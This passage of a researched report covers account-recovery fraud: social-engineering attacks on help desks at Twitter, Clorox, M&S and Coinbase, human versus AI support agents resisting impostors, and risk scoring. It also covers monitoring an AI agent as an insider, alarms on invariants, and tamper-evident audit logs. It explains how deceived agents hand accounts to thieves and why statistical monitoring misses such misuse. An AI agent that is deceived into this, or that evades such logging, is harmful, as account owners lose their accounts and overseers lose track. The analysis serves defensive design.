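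Support teams were also inconsistent. Some restored an account because it was barely used and little harm could follow, while others cited the same low use to refuse and suggested opening a new account. Nine sites let the researchers back in after explicitly warning that losing the second factor would mean losing the account. Thirteen others demanded identity or similar documents, and the researchers lost those accounts because they would not send any.

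The tests show what the sites accepted as proof, but not how often they can be deceived. The researchers owned the accounts and still controlled the mailboxes, so letting them in was often the right outcome, and some of the sites used software instead of staff. A thief with Ruth's password and access to her mailbox could have met the same demands on many of the sites, and her second factor would have added little protection.

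### Four companies whose own people let attackers in

#### Twitter, 2020

In July 2020, attackers phoned Twitter employees, claimed to be from the company's IT department and offered to fix a problem with remote access. They sent the employees to a fake login page and immediately typed the captured passwords into the real login page. This triggered a second-factor request, which some employees approved. New York's financial regulator counted four deceived employees, according to Cooley's (2020) summary of its findings in *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release*.

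The first employees the attackers deceived had no access to the tools that control users' accounts, so the attackers searched Twitter's internal website to find out who did. CPO Magazine's *July Twitter Hack Began With Stolen VPN Credentials* reports that they took over 130 accounts and used 45 of them, including Barack Obama's and Elon Musk's, to promote a scam that collected about $118,000 in bitcoin. The internal tools let them bypass every safeguard the account owners had set up, including passwords and second factors.

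The intruders also asked for full copies of users' data. They got seven, but Twitter's staff refused 52 more requests because company policy was to verify such requests by hand. The company first learned of the attack from employees who found the phone calls suspicious and reported them.

#### Clorox, 2023

The case most like Instagram's comes from a lawsuit that Clorox, a maker of cleaning products, filed against Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk. The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* reports Clorox's allegation that on August 11, 2023, a caller posing as an employee asked for new passwords and received them. According to the lawsuit, the help desk then reset the employee's second factor twice and changed the phone number for his texted codes without asking the caller to prove who he was. It also failed to send the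 emails that should have alerted the employee and his manager. The attacker later used the same method on a second employee, who worked in IT security.

Clorox alleges that the help desk removed the password, the second factor and the change notification for anyone who phoned. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) quotes a transcript in which the caller says, "I don't have a password, so I can't connect," and the employee offers to provide one. Clorox claims $380 million in damages.

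Cognizant responds that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help-desk tasks, which it performed reasonably, and that Clorox's own security was inept. The procedure that Clorox says the staff ignored required them to use an identity-checking tool, but if the tool was unavailable, they could ask for the employee's username and manager's name instead. An attacker who had done some research might have known both.

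#### Marks & Spencer, 2025

Intruders entered the systems of the British retailer Marks & Spencer (M&S) on April 17, 2025. In the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), the company's chairman, Archie Norman, says that the intruders impersonated someone using that person's details and that a third party was involved. He calls this "sophisticated impersonation" and denies that they simply asked for a new password.

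Muhammad Yahya Patel, an adviser at the security company Huntress, told Computer Weekly that the intruders phoned an outside service desk, pretended to be an employee and asked for a password reset. He and Norman may be describing the same call, since impersonating an employee ordinarily involves knowing their details. A reset would have got the intruders past the password, but not past the two-factor authentication that Norman said the company also used.

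M&S's *Reshaping for Growth* forecast that the attack would reduce the company's operating profit for the year by about £300 million before insurance and savings. M&S's *Full Year Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026) shows adjusted profit before tax falling from £881.1 million to £671.4 million. The second figure includes £100 million from insurers, without which the fall would have been about £310 million, although other causes may have contributed to it. M&S listed another £131.3 million of incident costs separately. Most of this damage came from what happened after the intruders got in, including the company's decision to protect its systems by shutting them down.

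#### Coinbase, 2025

According to *Protecting Our Customers* (2025), by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, criminals bribed overseas support staff to copy customer data that the staff could access as part of their jobs. Unlike staff who have been deceived, they knew what they were doing. The company says the breach exposed no passwords, private keys or funds.

The criminals used the data to pose as Coinbase employees and persuaded some customers to send them money. This bypassed all the login safeguards, because the real customer logged in and made the transfer. Coinbase refused to pay a $20 million ransom, and Fortune (2025) reports that the company expected to spend $180 million to $400 million on repairs and reimbursements. A later Fortune article reports that customers had sued TaskUs, an outsourcing company, for negligence, which TaskUs denies. It also reports that the same hackers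 had targeted other outsourcing companies, sometimes successfully.

### Would a trained person have refused?

The Princeton calls allow a rough test of The Next Web's claim. At AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon, staff had no good reason to refuse because the caller had passed the company's check. At Tracfone and US Mobile, staff should have refused all 20 calls but let the caller through in nine (45%). With only 20 calls, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 68%, but even the lower figure would mean that many trained people did not do what The Next Web expected. The Clorox allegations suggest the same.

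Human staff do sometimes refuse. They turned the Princeton callers away 11 times, all at the two carriers with checks the callers could not pass. Twitter's reviewers, whose policy was to verify every data request, refused 52. In both cases, good procedures seem to have mattered at least as much as the staff's judgment.

Goldin's comparison fits the AT&T employee who helped the caller guess a date. It fits most of the other SIM swaps less well, because those callers passed the carriers' checks without persuading anyone. It may not fit the Instagram takeovers either. If Meta is right that ordinary code failed to compare two addresses, the takeovers don't show whether Meta's model was easy to persuade.

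### Where people and models differ

In the available figures, attempts to deceive current models succeed less often than attempts to deceive human staff, though the figures come from different tests. Staff at two carriers gave in to 45% of callers who had failed every check, while OpenAI reported that direct attacks on GPT-6 Sol succeed about 0.01% of the time. The Princeton callers only gave wrong answers and then waited, and a current model with clear instructions would probably refuse them. Neither figure covers an impostor who has researched Ruth and gives the right answers.

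Human staff are harder to attack in bulk. A thief on the phone can hold only one conversation at a time. If he makes 30 calls a day and one in ten works, he takes over three accounts. Against an AI support agent that is deceived once in 1,000 chats, he would need 3,000 chats a day to take over as many. Nobody could type that many, but a simple program could send them, and the provider's system might answer them all at once. Thieves could automate phone calls too, but a call centre can answer only as many at once as it has staff for.

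Differences between human employees can help a persistent caller, who can keep trying until someone agrees, although a method that works on one employee may fail on the next. US Mobile's staff granted three SIM swaps in ten calls. If each new call had an independent 30% chance of success, someone who called five times would have about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of succeeding at least once. A thief gains less from retrying an AI support agent, but once a message works, he can reuse it on other accounts.

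Human staff can behave just as uniformly when they all follow the same bad rule. All ten T-Mobile employees asked for a PIN, then a one-time code, then details of recent calls, and all ten accepted the call details as proof of identity.

Companies tend to fix software faster than they change how staff work, once somebody finds the fault. Meta switched off its support tool on the day it says it discovered the attacks. Lee and colleagues notified the carriers in July 2019, and T-Mobile told them in January 2020 that it had stopped using call records as proof of identity. The US regulator adopted rules requiring better checks in November 2023, more than four years after the test calls. Clorox says it updated its instructions in January 2023 and that the help desk was still ignoring them in August. But software fixes can be slow too. Lee and colleagues found that nine of the 17 websites with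 the worst flaw had not fixed it despite a private warning.

Models have the clearest advantage on bribery, because they can't be paid. According to the newsletter writer Molly White, Coinbase's overseas support staff reportedly earned less than $5,000 a year. The Next Web puts the price of a short Instagram username in the thousands, so one stolen name could be worth as much as a year's wages in such a job. Replacing these workers with an AI agent removes many people a criminal could bribe, but the engineers who write the agent's instructions and hold its credentials could still be bribed. They are fewer and probably better paid, but one of them could change how the agent treats every account.

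The same goes for following a script. People get tired, feel sorry for callers and forget steps, while a model is less likely to skip a check because the queue is long. Lee and colleagues recommend training human staff but say training isn't enough without technical safeguards. They would hide a customer's details from staff until the caller passes a check, so that staff can't give the answers away, and would limit further attempts after a failure. Both measures would work equally well for an AI agent, because the account software would enforce them.

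### An experiment that would settle the question

It is unclear whether anyone has put the same recovery requests to human support staff and to current models. Lee and colleagues and Amft and colleagues did not test models, and the attack tests by Gray Swan, OpenAI and Anthropic measured only models. A direct comparison could work like this:

1. Researchers build a copy of a provider's support system, with invented customers who have realistic account histories.
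2. Experienced support staff and several current models handle requests by text chat, with the same instructions and the same tools.
3. Some of the requests come from people playing owners who have lost a phone or a mailbox. Others come from impostors, some of whom know only a username while others have researched their victim.
4. For half the requests, the software refuses any change until the customer has passed a check. For the other half, the person or model decides.
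5. The researchers count accounts handed to impostors and owners turned away.

The impostors should also be allowed to share what worked and try again in a second round. This would measure how well a successful method carries over from one employee to another and from one chat with a model to the next.

The number of requests depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. If impostors succeed at rate p₁ with people and p₂ with models, each group must handle about

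n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

impostor requests. The constant gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. Telling 10% from 5% takes about 430 requests per group, which is affordable. Telling 2% from 1% takes about 2,300. The formula also assumes that the requests are independent, so the researchers would need dozens of staff and many different impostors, and should not send one story to one model 430 times.

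Staff will be more careful than usual if they know that a chat is a test. Amft and colleagues avoided this by contacting support teams without warning, with approval from an ethics board, and explaining afterwards. Four websites then withdrew, and the researchers deleted the data from those sites. A provider could instead ask its staff to agree in advance to occasional test requests, then mix these requests with real ones over several months.

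If people refused far more impostors than models did when nothing else enforced the check, The Next Web would be right about what Meta lost by automating the job. Similar refusal rates would support Goldin. The results with enforced checks would show whether the choice between people and models still matters when the software can block either.

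## Can monitoring catch misuse by an authorized agent?

Human staff and AI models will both sometimes hand an account to the wrong person, so a provider needs a way to notice when this happens. Meta took 44 days to notice the Instagram takeovers. Large services already look for suspicious logins, and many companies monitor their own employees. Both methods usually compare new activity with past activity, which works poorly for a support agent that resets passwords for strangers all day.

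### How a login gets its risk score

Few companies publish how their risk-based authentication works. LinkedIn is a partial exception, because Freeman, Jain and colleagues (2016), in *Who Are You?*, described a scoring method and tested it on the company's login data. For a login to user u's account with features x₁, x₂ and so on, such as the network address and the browser, the score is

score = ∏ₖ [ p(attack | xₖ) × p(xₖ) / p(xₖ | u) ] × p(u | attack) / p(u)

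Here p(xₖ) is how common a feature is across the service, and p(xₖ | u) is how common it is in the user's own legitimate logins. The term p(attack | xₖ) reflects the feature's reputation, such as a network address's history of abuse. The last fraction compares how likely attackers are to choose this account with how often its owner logs in.

Suppose Ruth uses a rare browser for 90% of her logins, while only 5% of all logins to the service come from it. Using that browser multiplies her score by 0.05/0.9, or about 0.06. If a stranger uses a browser that accounts for 60% of all logins but only 2% of Ruth's, that multiplies his score by 0.6/0.02, or 30, making it about 540 times hers. If he copies her browser, this difference disappears. The provider allows logins with low scores, asks for more proof when the score is in a middle range, and can refuse logins with the highest scores.

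The researchers set the threshold so that 10% of legitimate logins would count as suspicious. The method then caught 77% of logins to accounts that LinkedIn's security team knew attackers had compromised. It also caught 99% of simulated attackers who knew the victim's password and country, and 74% of those who also copied the victim's browser. Without the reputation data, which identified network addresses with a bad history, it caught 19% of the attackers who copied the browser.

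A larger test gave similar results. *Pump Up Password Security!* (Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2022) applied the same kind of score to 31.3 million login attempts at a service of the Norwegian telecoms company Telenor. It used 87 takeovers that Telenor had confirmed to represent the attackers who are hardest to catch, those who know a great deal about their victim. To catch 78% of these takeovers, the system would have had to ask a typical user with 12 past logins for more proof of identity about once every six logins, and to catch 90% it would have had to ask at every login.

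### Why a good score may not help

According to Krebs on Security, the video of the Instagram attack appears to show the attacker using a VPN, a service that disguises a user's location, with a network address in or near the victim's home town. Several large services have paid little attention to such small changes in location. In *Is This Really You?*, Wiefling, Lo Iacono and Dürmuth (2020) built up login histories for test accounts in Cologne. Google, Amazon and LinkedIn then asked for further proof of identity when a login came from Paris, but not when it came from Frankfurt. In late 2022, Makowski and Pöhn (2023), in *Evaluation of Real-World Risk-Based Authentication at Online Services Revisited*, found that Facebook ignored changes of location within the country but often blocked logins from abroad. Instagram's settings may differ, but if they are similar, a nearby address would have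 raised little suspicion.

A bigger problem than location is that these scores rate logins, but the decisive event on Instagram was a reset link that Meta's own system sent. That system presumably used the same servers and credentials for fraudulent resets as for legitimate ones, so its connection would not have looked unusual.

A risk score could still have stopped the thief when he logged in with the new password, but only if the extra code it triggered went somewhere he couldn't read it. If the support agent had already added his address to the account, he might have received the code himself. A provider may also be lenient about a new device just after a recovery, because many honest users need recovery after losing their old device. Meta has not said whether risk scores stopped any of the attackers at login.

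After an account recovery, a provider could limit what the user can do. *Adaptive Authorization as a Second Line of Defense* (2026) proposes restricting permissions after login according to the remaining risk, how critical each operation is, and how much functionality the user would lose. For a week after recovering an Instagram account, someone might be able to post photos but not transfer the username. This limit would have made short usernames harder to sell, but it would not have kept intruders out of private messages.

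Some providers also score recovery requests for risk. *Is It Really You Who Forgot the Password?* (Büttner, Pedersen and colleagues, 2024) found signs of this at Google, LinkedIn and Amazon, but not at Dropbox or the games shop GOG. Google sometimes asked for an old password or a phone already linked to the account. LinkedIn and Amazon only added a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block automated programs, which does not stop a person typing into a support chat. Even Google's approach protects only the recovery routes that use it, so a provider that adds a support agent has to score requests made through that agent too.

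### Monitoring the agent as an insider

To catch misuse by employees, a company can build a baseline of each person's normal behavior, such as working hours and the number of accounts they access per day, and send an alert when their behavior deviates from it. The security industry calls this user and entity behavior analytics, where "entity" includes programs and machines.

*Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) describes a method of this kind for logins to business software. It scores new activity against baselines with a model such as an isolation forest, which rates an event as unusual if a few random splits of the data separate it from the rest. This doesn't require examples of past attacks. The method is meant to help detect slow attacks that stay below the fixed limits of older monitoring systems, but the paper presents a reference design and does not claim to have demonstrated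 how well it works.

Comparing daily activity with a baseline is better at catching misuse by a human clerk than by an AI support agent, which handles far more requests. Suppose a clerk resets 40 passwords on an average day. If requests arrive independently, the daily count has a standard deviation of about 6 (√40), so 30 fraudulent resets by a bribed clerk would put the count almost five standard deviations above average. If an agent averages 100,000 resets a day, the standard deviation is about 316, and 30 extra resets would be well within normal variation. Even 450 extra would be only 1.4 standard deviations above average, a rise that chance would produce about one day in 13. Real demand also changes with weekdays, holidays and outages, which makes such a rise even harder to notice.

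Monitoring can also compare a clerk's activity with their usual hours and customers. A clerk who opens celebrities' accounts at midnight would stand out, but the same access by an agent that works at all hours for all customers would not.

Narrower baselines help if attackers prefer a recognizable kind of account, such as those with short usernames. If a service normally resets 20 such accounts a day, a day with 60 would stand out, although the 40 extra resets would be hard to notice in the total for all accounts. But the provider has to guess the preference in advance, and attackers who learn which accounts it watches can choose others.

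The baseline also has to come from a period without fraud. If it includes data from an attack, the monitoring system could treat the fraudulent resets as normal activity for the agent.

### What a 1% false alarm rate adds up to

A detector could examine each reset instead of the daily total. How useful its alerts are depends on both its accuracy and how rare fraud is.

Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026), which it sent to users, dates the attacks to a period of 45 days, so its total of 20,225 people averages at most about 450 accounts a day. The other figures here are assumptions, because Meta has not published its own:

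- the support agent performs 100,000 resets a day, including the 450 frauds;
- a detector catches 90% of frauds;
- it wrongly flags 1% of honest resets.

The detector catches 405 frauds and misses 45. It also flags 1% of the 99,550 honest resets, or about 996. That makes roughly 1,400 alerts a day, of which 29% are real. If f is the share of resets that are fraudulent, d the detection rate and a the false alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

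df / [df + a(1 − f)]

Staff would need 70 hours a day to review every alert at three minutes each. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists a similar concern, oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene".

The attacks were probably not spread evenly over the 45 days. With the same assumptions, the number of frauds makes a large difference:

| Frauds per day | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
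|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 450 | 405 | 996 | 29% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 950 | 83% |

The alerts are least informative at the start of an attack, when stopping it would protect the most people. By the time most alerts are real, thousands of owners are losing their accounts each day, and many have probably already complained.

The assumed detector may also be more accurate than a real one. Freeman and colleagues tested a detector that caught 77% of known compromises and wrongly flagged 10% of legitimate logins. At those rates, the detector here would raise about 10,300 alerts a day, and only 3.4% of them would be real. The rates come from logins, so they are only a rough guide to resets.

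The provider could automatically delay each flagged reset or ask for another form of proof, as it does with suspicious logins, instead of sending every alert to a person. This would make false alarms less burdensome, but the security team would still be unsure whether an attack is under way.

### An alarm on a rule that should never be broken

A provider can avoid most of this problem by monitoring for violations of a rule that its software should never break, such as "no reset link goes to an address not on file". A legitimate reset never breaks this rule, however unusual the customer, so a single violation shows that something has failed. The provider can then switch off the tool while engineers investigate.

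Meta's system should have made this same comparison before it sent each link. The alarm is useful because that check may be missing or faulty, so the two must not share code. A separate program could read the log of outgoing messages and compare each destination with the account's address history. If Meta had run such a program and acted on its first alarm, the attack could have ended after a few accounts instead of continuing for weeks.

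The program must use the addresses on the account before the support conversation began, in case the agent has just added a stranger's address. A second alarm could flag any address added without a login or an approved recovery.

Some alarms will be false. Two databases may briefly disagree after a user legitimately changes their address, or one program may distinguish capital from lowercase letters while another does not. If such faults affected one reset in a million, a service with 100,000 resets a day would get a false alarm about every ten days, which is rare enough for a team to investigate each one properly.

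#### Cases the rule cannot cover

Some rightful owners have lost their old email address and need a link sent to a new one, so a simple ban on new addresses would treat their recoveries as violations. In tests between October 2021 and March 2022, Büttner and colleagues found that Google allowed this kind of recovery in one case. A user with text-message 2FA who tried to recover an account from a familiar browser could verify the phone and register a new email address. Google sent the reset link there after 48 hours, and during the wait it notified the owner, who could stop the process.

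The provider can write these conditions into the rule instead. A link may go to a new address only if the user has verified the phone, 48 hours have passed, and the owner has received notices and has not objected. A program can check all of this. When a reviewer restores an account because the owner's story was convincing, a program can confirm that the reviewer approved the request, but not that the reviewer was right.

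The rule also misses a thief who controls the address on file. If he has broken into Ruth's mailbox, the link goes to the correct address and he reads it there.

Statistical monitoring works better on the exceptions than on all resets. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 daily resets go to new addresses, and all 450 frauds are among them. The detector that catches 90% of frauds and wrongly flags 1% of honest resets would raise about 420 alerts, of which 96% would be real. Honest people who have lost their phone and mailbox tend to look suspicious, so the false alarm rate would probably be higher in this group. If it were 10%, 72% of the alerts would still be real.

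The owner can also detect fraud, if she takes the notice seriously. *Who is Trying to Access My Account?* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 258 people in the United States about alerts triggered by someone else's activity, including attempts to reset their password. About 46% suspected that such an alert might be phishing, and 65% said they would log in to check. If they found nothing wrong, they would do nothing more. This could defeat a 48-hour waiting period like Google's, because an owner who logs in before it ends will find her account working normally. The provider should therefore show the pending recovery, with a button to cancel it, on the first screen after login.

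### What the log has to record

After an alert, investigators need to find every affected account and work out how the fraud happened. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) identifies "missing attribution" as a recurring failure in incidents with AI coding agents. Services can't distinguish an agent's actions from those of its human user, and nothing ties an action to the person who authorized it. In account support, a log with the same gap might record only that "Ruth" changed her address, even if the agent made the change.

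A more useful entry for a fraudulent reset could look like this:

```
requester:  not logged in; chat session 81F3; network address
agent:      support agent, release 14; tool "send reset link"
target:     Ruth's account
action:     link sent to an address not on record
evidence:   none
authority:  support tool's own credential; reset policy, version 3
outcome:    allowed
```

Investigators can use the requester field to find requests about other accounts from the same session or network address. The agent field shows which software release made the mistake. If the evidence was a forged document or a worthless code, they can search for every other reset that relied on the same kind of evidence. The authority field shows whether the action relied on Ruth's own permission or the provider's override, and which policy allowed it.

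The log's evidence field should hold the result of a check by other software, or state that no such check took place, because a model's own summary may only repeat a thief's claim. The log should also include refused requests, because a hundred refusals from one source may be the first sign that someone is looking for a weakness.

These details could also have helped Meta give a more exact count of victims than its upper bound. With a record of the evidence, Meta could have separated owners who had offered good proof from everyone else, although it still couldn't have distinguished an owner whom the tool never asked for proof from a thief.

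An intruder or a dishonest employee may try to edit the log. In Ganesan's design, a separate program holds the agent's login keys and writes a signed record each time it approves or refuses an action, using a key the agent can't access. Each record also includes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the one before it:

hᵢ = H(recordᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Changing an old record changes its hash and every later hash. The services the agent uses receive the latest hash with each request, so their copies would not match if an insider rewrote the whole chain. An administrator could stop the program, but this would leave a visible gap. Ganesan has not yet built a full implementation.

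Dantuluri and Sundi found that neither the three agent frameworks they examined nor the MCP standard provided a complete, tamper-evident audit trail by default, so developers have to add one themselves. They recommend that every privileged action be traceable through a chain of delegation to the human who granted the authority.

Ganesan's design requires a named person to approve each agent's permissions with a passkey. Account recovery often has no such person, because a locked-out user may not have a passkey. The provider can name the employee who approved the reset policy and record which chat led to the reset. But if the person in that chat was a thief using a VPN and a new mailbox, the provider may be able to use the log to find every account he took and still not know who he is.

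## How many rightful owners does stricter recovery lock out?

A provider could stop most fraudulent recoveries by refusing every doubtful request, but many of those requests come from rightful owners. Strict recovery is easy to defend if it turns away one owner for every thief, but the case for keeping some override authority is much stronger if it turns away 50 owners per thief.

Owners often have little to fall back on. In their survey of Google and Apple users, Büttner and Gruschka also worked out what each person could lose before losing the account. Suppose Ruth can get in with her phone alone, or with a tablet and a password she remembers:

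account = phone OR (memory AND tablet)

She can lose any one of these and still get in, but not both the phone and the tablet. Losing a single item would have locked out ten of the 94 Google users and 17 of the 91 Apple users, and in 26 of these 27 cases that item was their main phone. The model did not include Apple's customer service or recovery contacts, so some of the Apple users may have had another way back in.

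An owner who has lost every way to log in needs help from the provider, and some of the Instagram victims said they couldn't reach a human at Meta. When Meta announced its support assistant, the most reliable route to live support was a Meta Verified subscription, according to Engadget's *Meta says it's fixing its broken support system*, and many users said even that service couldn't handle complex problems. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026) describes how hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a group called JuneteenthNY, and Meta then deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, all without success until The New York Times intervened. Her case shows that an owner with good evidence can still fail to recover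 an account, but not how often this happens.

### What Meta's recovery figures measure

Meta's only published figure on recovery is an increase of more than 30% in the "relative success rate" for hacked accounts in the US and Canada in 2025. Meta did not give the number of accounts or the starting rate, so the rate could have risen from 10% to just over 13%, or from 60% to just over 78%.

The figure also leaves out owners who lost a phone or forgot a password without being hacked. It is reported without a count of the accounts Meta gave to the wrong person. A success rate means little without an error rate, because a system that approved every request would let every owner back in.

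The figure also doesn't measure the effect of the support assistant, which Meta was only beginning to test on Facebook when it published the number in December 2025. The company credited other changes, such as clearer recovery options and better recognition of familiar devices. When Meta extended the assistant to more countries in March 2026, it gave no new recovery rate and reported only that most people who left feedback had a positive experience. That feedback could concern any support question, including notification settings, so there is no before-and-after comparison for account recovery.

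Meta may already have a better measure, because its total of 20,225 may include rightful owners who got back in only because the address comparison was missing. A count of those owners would partly show how many the repair locks out, but Meta hasn't published one.

### When the second factor is gone

Gerlitz, Häring and colleagues (2023), in *Adventures in Recovery Land*, tested account recovery at 78 popular services. They turned on 2FA, set up no additional backup, and tried to log in without the second factor while still having access to their email. They got back into 41 of the 78 accounts (52.6%).

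This is very close to the 52% in *We've Disabled MFA for You*. Both studies count websites, so a small forum has the same weight as a service with a billion users, and neither study shows what share of people end up locked out.

Some of the lockouts had little to do with security. Gerlitz and colleagues found that 28 of the services never mentioned during setup that a user might lose the second factor. About four-fifths offered a backup method, but only about a fifth required users to set one up. At the login screen, 20 services linked directly to a form for users who had lost their second factor, while 14 offered neither a link nor a reminder to use a backup. A service could fix these problems without making recovery easier for a thief.

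### Where the provider cannot help

Tuta, an encrypted email service, comes close to having no override. It can't read its users' mailboxes, so someone who forgets their password needs a 64-character recovery code, of which Tuta has no usable copy. Höltervennhoff, Wöhler and colleagues surveyed 281 Tuta users, with the company's cooperation, for *A Mixed-Methods Study on User Experiences and Challenges of Recovery Codes* (2024). Of the 29 who had tried to recover their account, 20 succeeded and seven lost it.

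That is a loss rate of 24%, although with so few people the true rate could plausibly be from about 12% to 42%. The 24% figure is probably too low, because the researchers recruited through a newsletter sent to users' Tuta addresses, and people who had lost their accounts may no longer have received it. On the other hand, at least one of the 29 had trouble because Tuta closes free accounts after six months without a login, which has nothing to do with recovery codes.

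The researchers also read requests for help on Reddit. In 37 threads, the user had lost both the password and the recovery code. In another 31, the user still had the code but it didn't work. One of these users had confused the digit 1 with a capital I.

*SoK: Web Authentication in the Age of End-to-End Encryption* (2024) notes that users don't always know that nobody can restore their access if they get locked out. Among the 229 Tuta users who knew about the recovery code, 29 believed that support staff could help someone who had lost both secrets, and 51 weren't sure. Most of the 229 were keen users of a privacy service, so the misunderstanding is probably more common elsewhere.

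Removing the override can also make a theft permanent, because the override that lets a support agent give Ruth's account to a thief is often the one the provider would use to take it back. One user in the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues wrote of a hacked account, "No chance of recovery then!"

#### Lost passkeys

Passkeys have made the question more pressing. *The State of Passkeys 2026*, a survey that the FIDO Alliance commissioned in April 2026, found that 75% of 11,000 consumers in ten countries had enabled a passkey on at least some accounts. *Device-Bound vs. Synced Credentials* (2025) concludes that a passkey tied to one device offers no easy recovery if the owner loses it. A synced passkey lowers the risk of lockout, but how much depends on how many devices hold a copy and whether the owner remembers the master password of the program that stores it.

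In the FIDO survey, 89% of 1,400 decision-makers at large organizations were also confident that they could restore access for employees who lose a passkey. Of that confident group, 51% cited a secure administrative recovery process, which is a form of override authority, and 40% cited verification by a manager or colleague, which a photo-sharing service doesn't have. Some gave both answers. These figures measure confidence rather than actual recoveries, and the Alliance promotes passkeys. There appears to be no public count from 2025 or 2026 of consumers who lost an account along with a passkey.

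### Thefts prevented and owners refused

Without real rates, an invented example can at least show what the answer depends on. Suppose a provider receives one million recovery requests, of which 0.5% are fraudulent, and currently grants all of them. A stricter rule would stop every fraud but refuse 10% of owners. It would prevent 5,000 thefts and turn away 99,500 owners, about 20 for each theft prevented.

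If f is the share of requests that are fraudulent and r is the share of owners the rule refuses, the number of owners refused per theft prevented is

r(1 − f) / f

| Fraudulent requests | Thefts prevented | Owners refused | Owners per theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 500 | 99,950 | 200 |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 99,500 | 20 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 95,000 | 1.9 |

The result depends as much on the existing rule as on the fraud rate. If the provider already stops 90% of frauds, the stricter rule prevents only 500 more thefts in the middle row, and it locks out 199 rightful owners for each theft prevented. But a provider can't assume that fraud will stay rare under a generous rule, because thieves go where their requests succeed. Word of the Instagram method, for example, spread through Telegram in a day.

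A refusal may also be temporary. Ruth might find her saved codes in a drawer the next week, or prove her identity some other way. The rule does more good than harm if a theft costs at least 20 times as much as a refusal, and that ratio varies a great deal between accounts. Saxe (2021), in *Account Recovery*, a guide for identity professionals, accordingly treats consumer, enterprise, education and government accounts separately, and includes having no recovery among the options. With invented costs, and the same 0.5% fraud rate throughout, the comparison might look like this:

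| Account | Cost of a theft | Cost of a refusal | Ratio | Rule with the lower total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account, with a branch nearby | $5,000 | $50 | 100 | Strict |
| Ordinary dormant profile | $20 | $20 | 1 | Generous |
| Government benefits, online only | $2,000 | $500 | 4 | Generous |
| Government benefits, with a local office | $2,000 | $50 | 40 | Strict |

A bank can be strict about account recovery because it knows its customers' legal names. A customer who fails online can take her passport to a branch, so she loses an afternoon. A refusal would do her much more harm if she were abroad and her rent was due.

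Thieves have little interest in most dormant profiles, so a refusal mainly keeps someone from their old photographs. They are more likely to want an account with a short username or a famous name. If 30 of every 100 requests for such accounts came from thieves, the strict rule would refuse seven owners and stop 30 thefts. A theft would also harm people other than the owner, as when intruders posted a pro-Iranian image to the followers of the Obama White House account.

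The survey of encrypted services describes "break-glass" proposals, in which anyone who knows a username can request access to the account, and the account opens after a set time unless an owner who is still logged in rejects the request. This would lock out very few owners, but it works poorly here because a thief willing to wait could get into any account its owner isn't watching.

Both mistakes can be serious with a government account. A thief might redirect someone's benefits, while refusing the rightful owner might leave her without money for food, and she can't get those benefits elsewhere. In the table, opening a local office reverses the result even though the online rule stays the same. A provider can be strict online if it gives the people it refuses a slower way to prove their identity.

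A provider can also apply the strict rule only to suspicious requests, which *There’s More Than Just Login Protection* describes as risk-based account recovery. If a risk score flagged 80% of the frauds and 10% of the owners in the original example, applying the strict rule to that group would prevent 4,000 thefts and refuse 9,950 owners, or about 2.5 owners per theft prevented. The flagged owners would probably include many who had lost everything, so the rule might refuse 30% of them instead of 10%. Even then, it would refuse about 7.5 owners per theft prevented.

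### Letting users choose stricter recovery

Another compromise is to let people who expect to be attacked accept a higher risk of lockout in advance, as Google's Advanced Protection Program does. Google recommends the program for journalists, activists, political campaign staff and others at elevated risk, and requires them to log in with a passkey or security key. When it launched the program in 2017, Google also promised extra reviews before restoring an enrolled account, because impostors often pretend to be locked out. For work accounts, Google's *Guard against targeted attacks* lists "Account recovery through admin" among the program's policies, so the employer controls the override.

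If the users most likely to be targeted choose the strict rule, it prevents far more thefts for each owner it refuses. Suppose 2% of users choose it, and they are the targets of 40% of the frauds in the original example. The rule would then refuse 1,990 owners and prevent 2,000 thefts. Those owners would also have accepted the risk of being refused, unlike people who had the rule imposed on them.

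Google doesn't appear to have published how many people have enrolled in its Advanced Protection Program. New members needed two physical security keys until July 2024, but since then a passkey has been enough, according to Vumetric's *Google removes enrollment barrier for prospective Advanced Protection Program users* (2024). In January 2023, only two of the 94 Google users in Büttner and Gruschka's survey used a security key, so very few of them could have been members. Passkeys are now common, so equipment is less of an obstacle, but people still have to think of themselves as targets.

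Many users don't opt in to stricter recovery. The 20,225 Meta users had not turned on 2FA, which is easier and less drastic than giving up ordinary recovery. The owner of an abandoned account won't return to change its settings either. An optional scheme therefore protects some likely victims very well but leaves everyone else under the default rule.

A thief can also turn on strict recovery without the owner's consent. Höltervennhoff and colleagues mention reports of iPhone thieves who created or changed the recovery key, locking owners out of their Apple accounts. A provider offering this setting should require more than an unlocked phone to turn it on, and should let the owner reverse it for some days afterwards.

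### Who bears the loss

When recovery rules are lenient, the owners of stolen accounts bear most of the loss, along with anyone the thief deceives by impersonating them. A bank may have to refund a customer, but a social network seldom pays for a lost username or a leaked message. Strict rules shift the loss to owners who can't produce the required evidence. People whose only device is a phone are more likely to be locked out than people who also have a laptop, a tablet and a printer for their recovery codes.

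Account thefts are more visible to a provider than lockouts of rightful owners. Meta had to report the possible thefts to state attorneys general, and the takeovers made headlines for weeks. Breach-notification laws don't require a company to count the owners it turns away, and many of those owners open a new account. A provider that reacts mainly to publicity could therefore make account recovery too easy until a scandal, then too strict.

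To settle the trade-off, providers would need to publish several figures for each recovery method:

- how many people ask, and what share get back in within a day, a week and a month;
- how many successful recoveries another person later disputes, and how many of those disputes prove correct;
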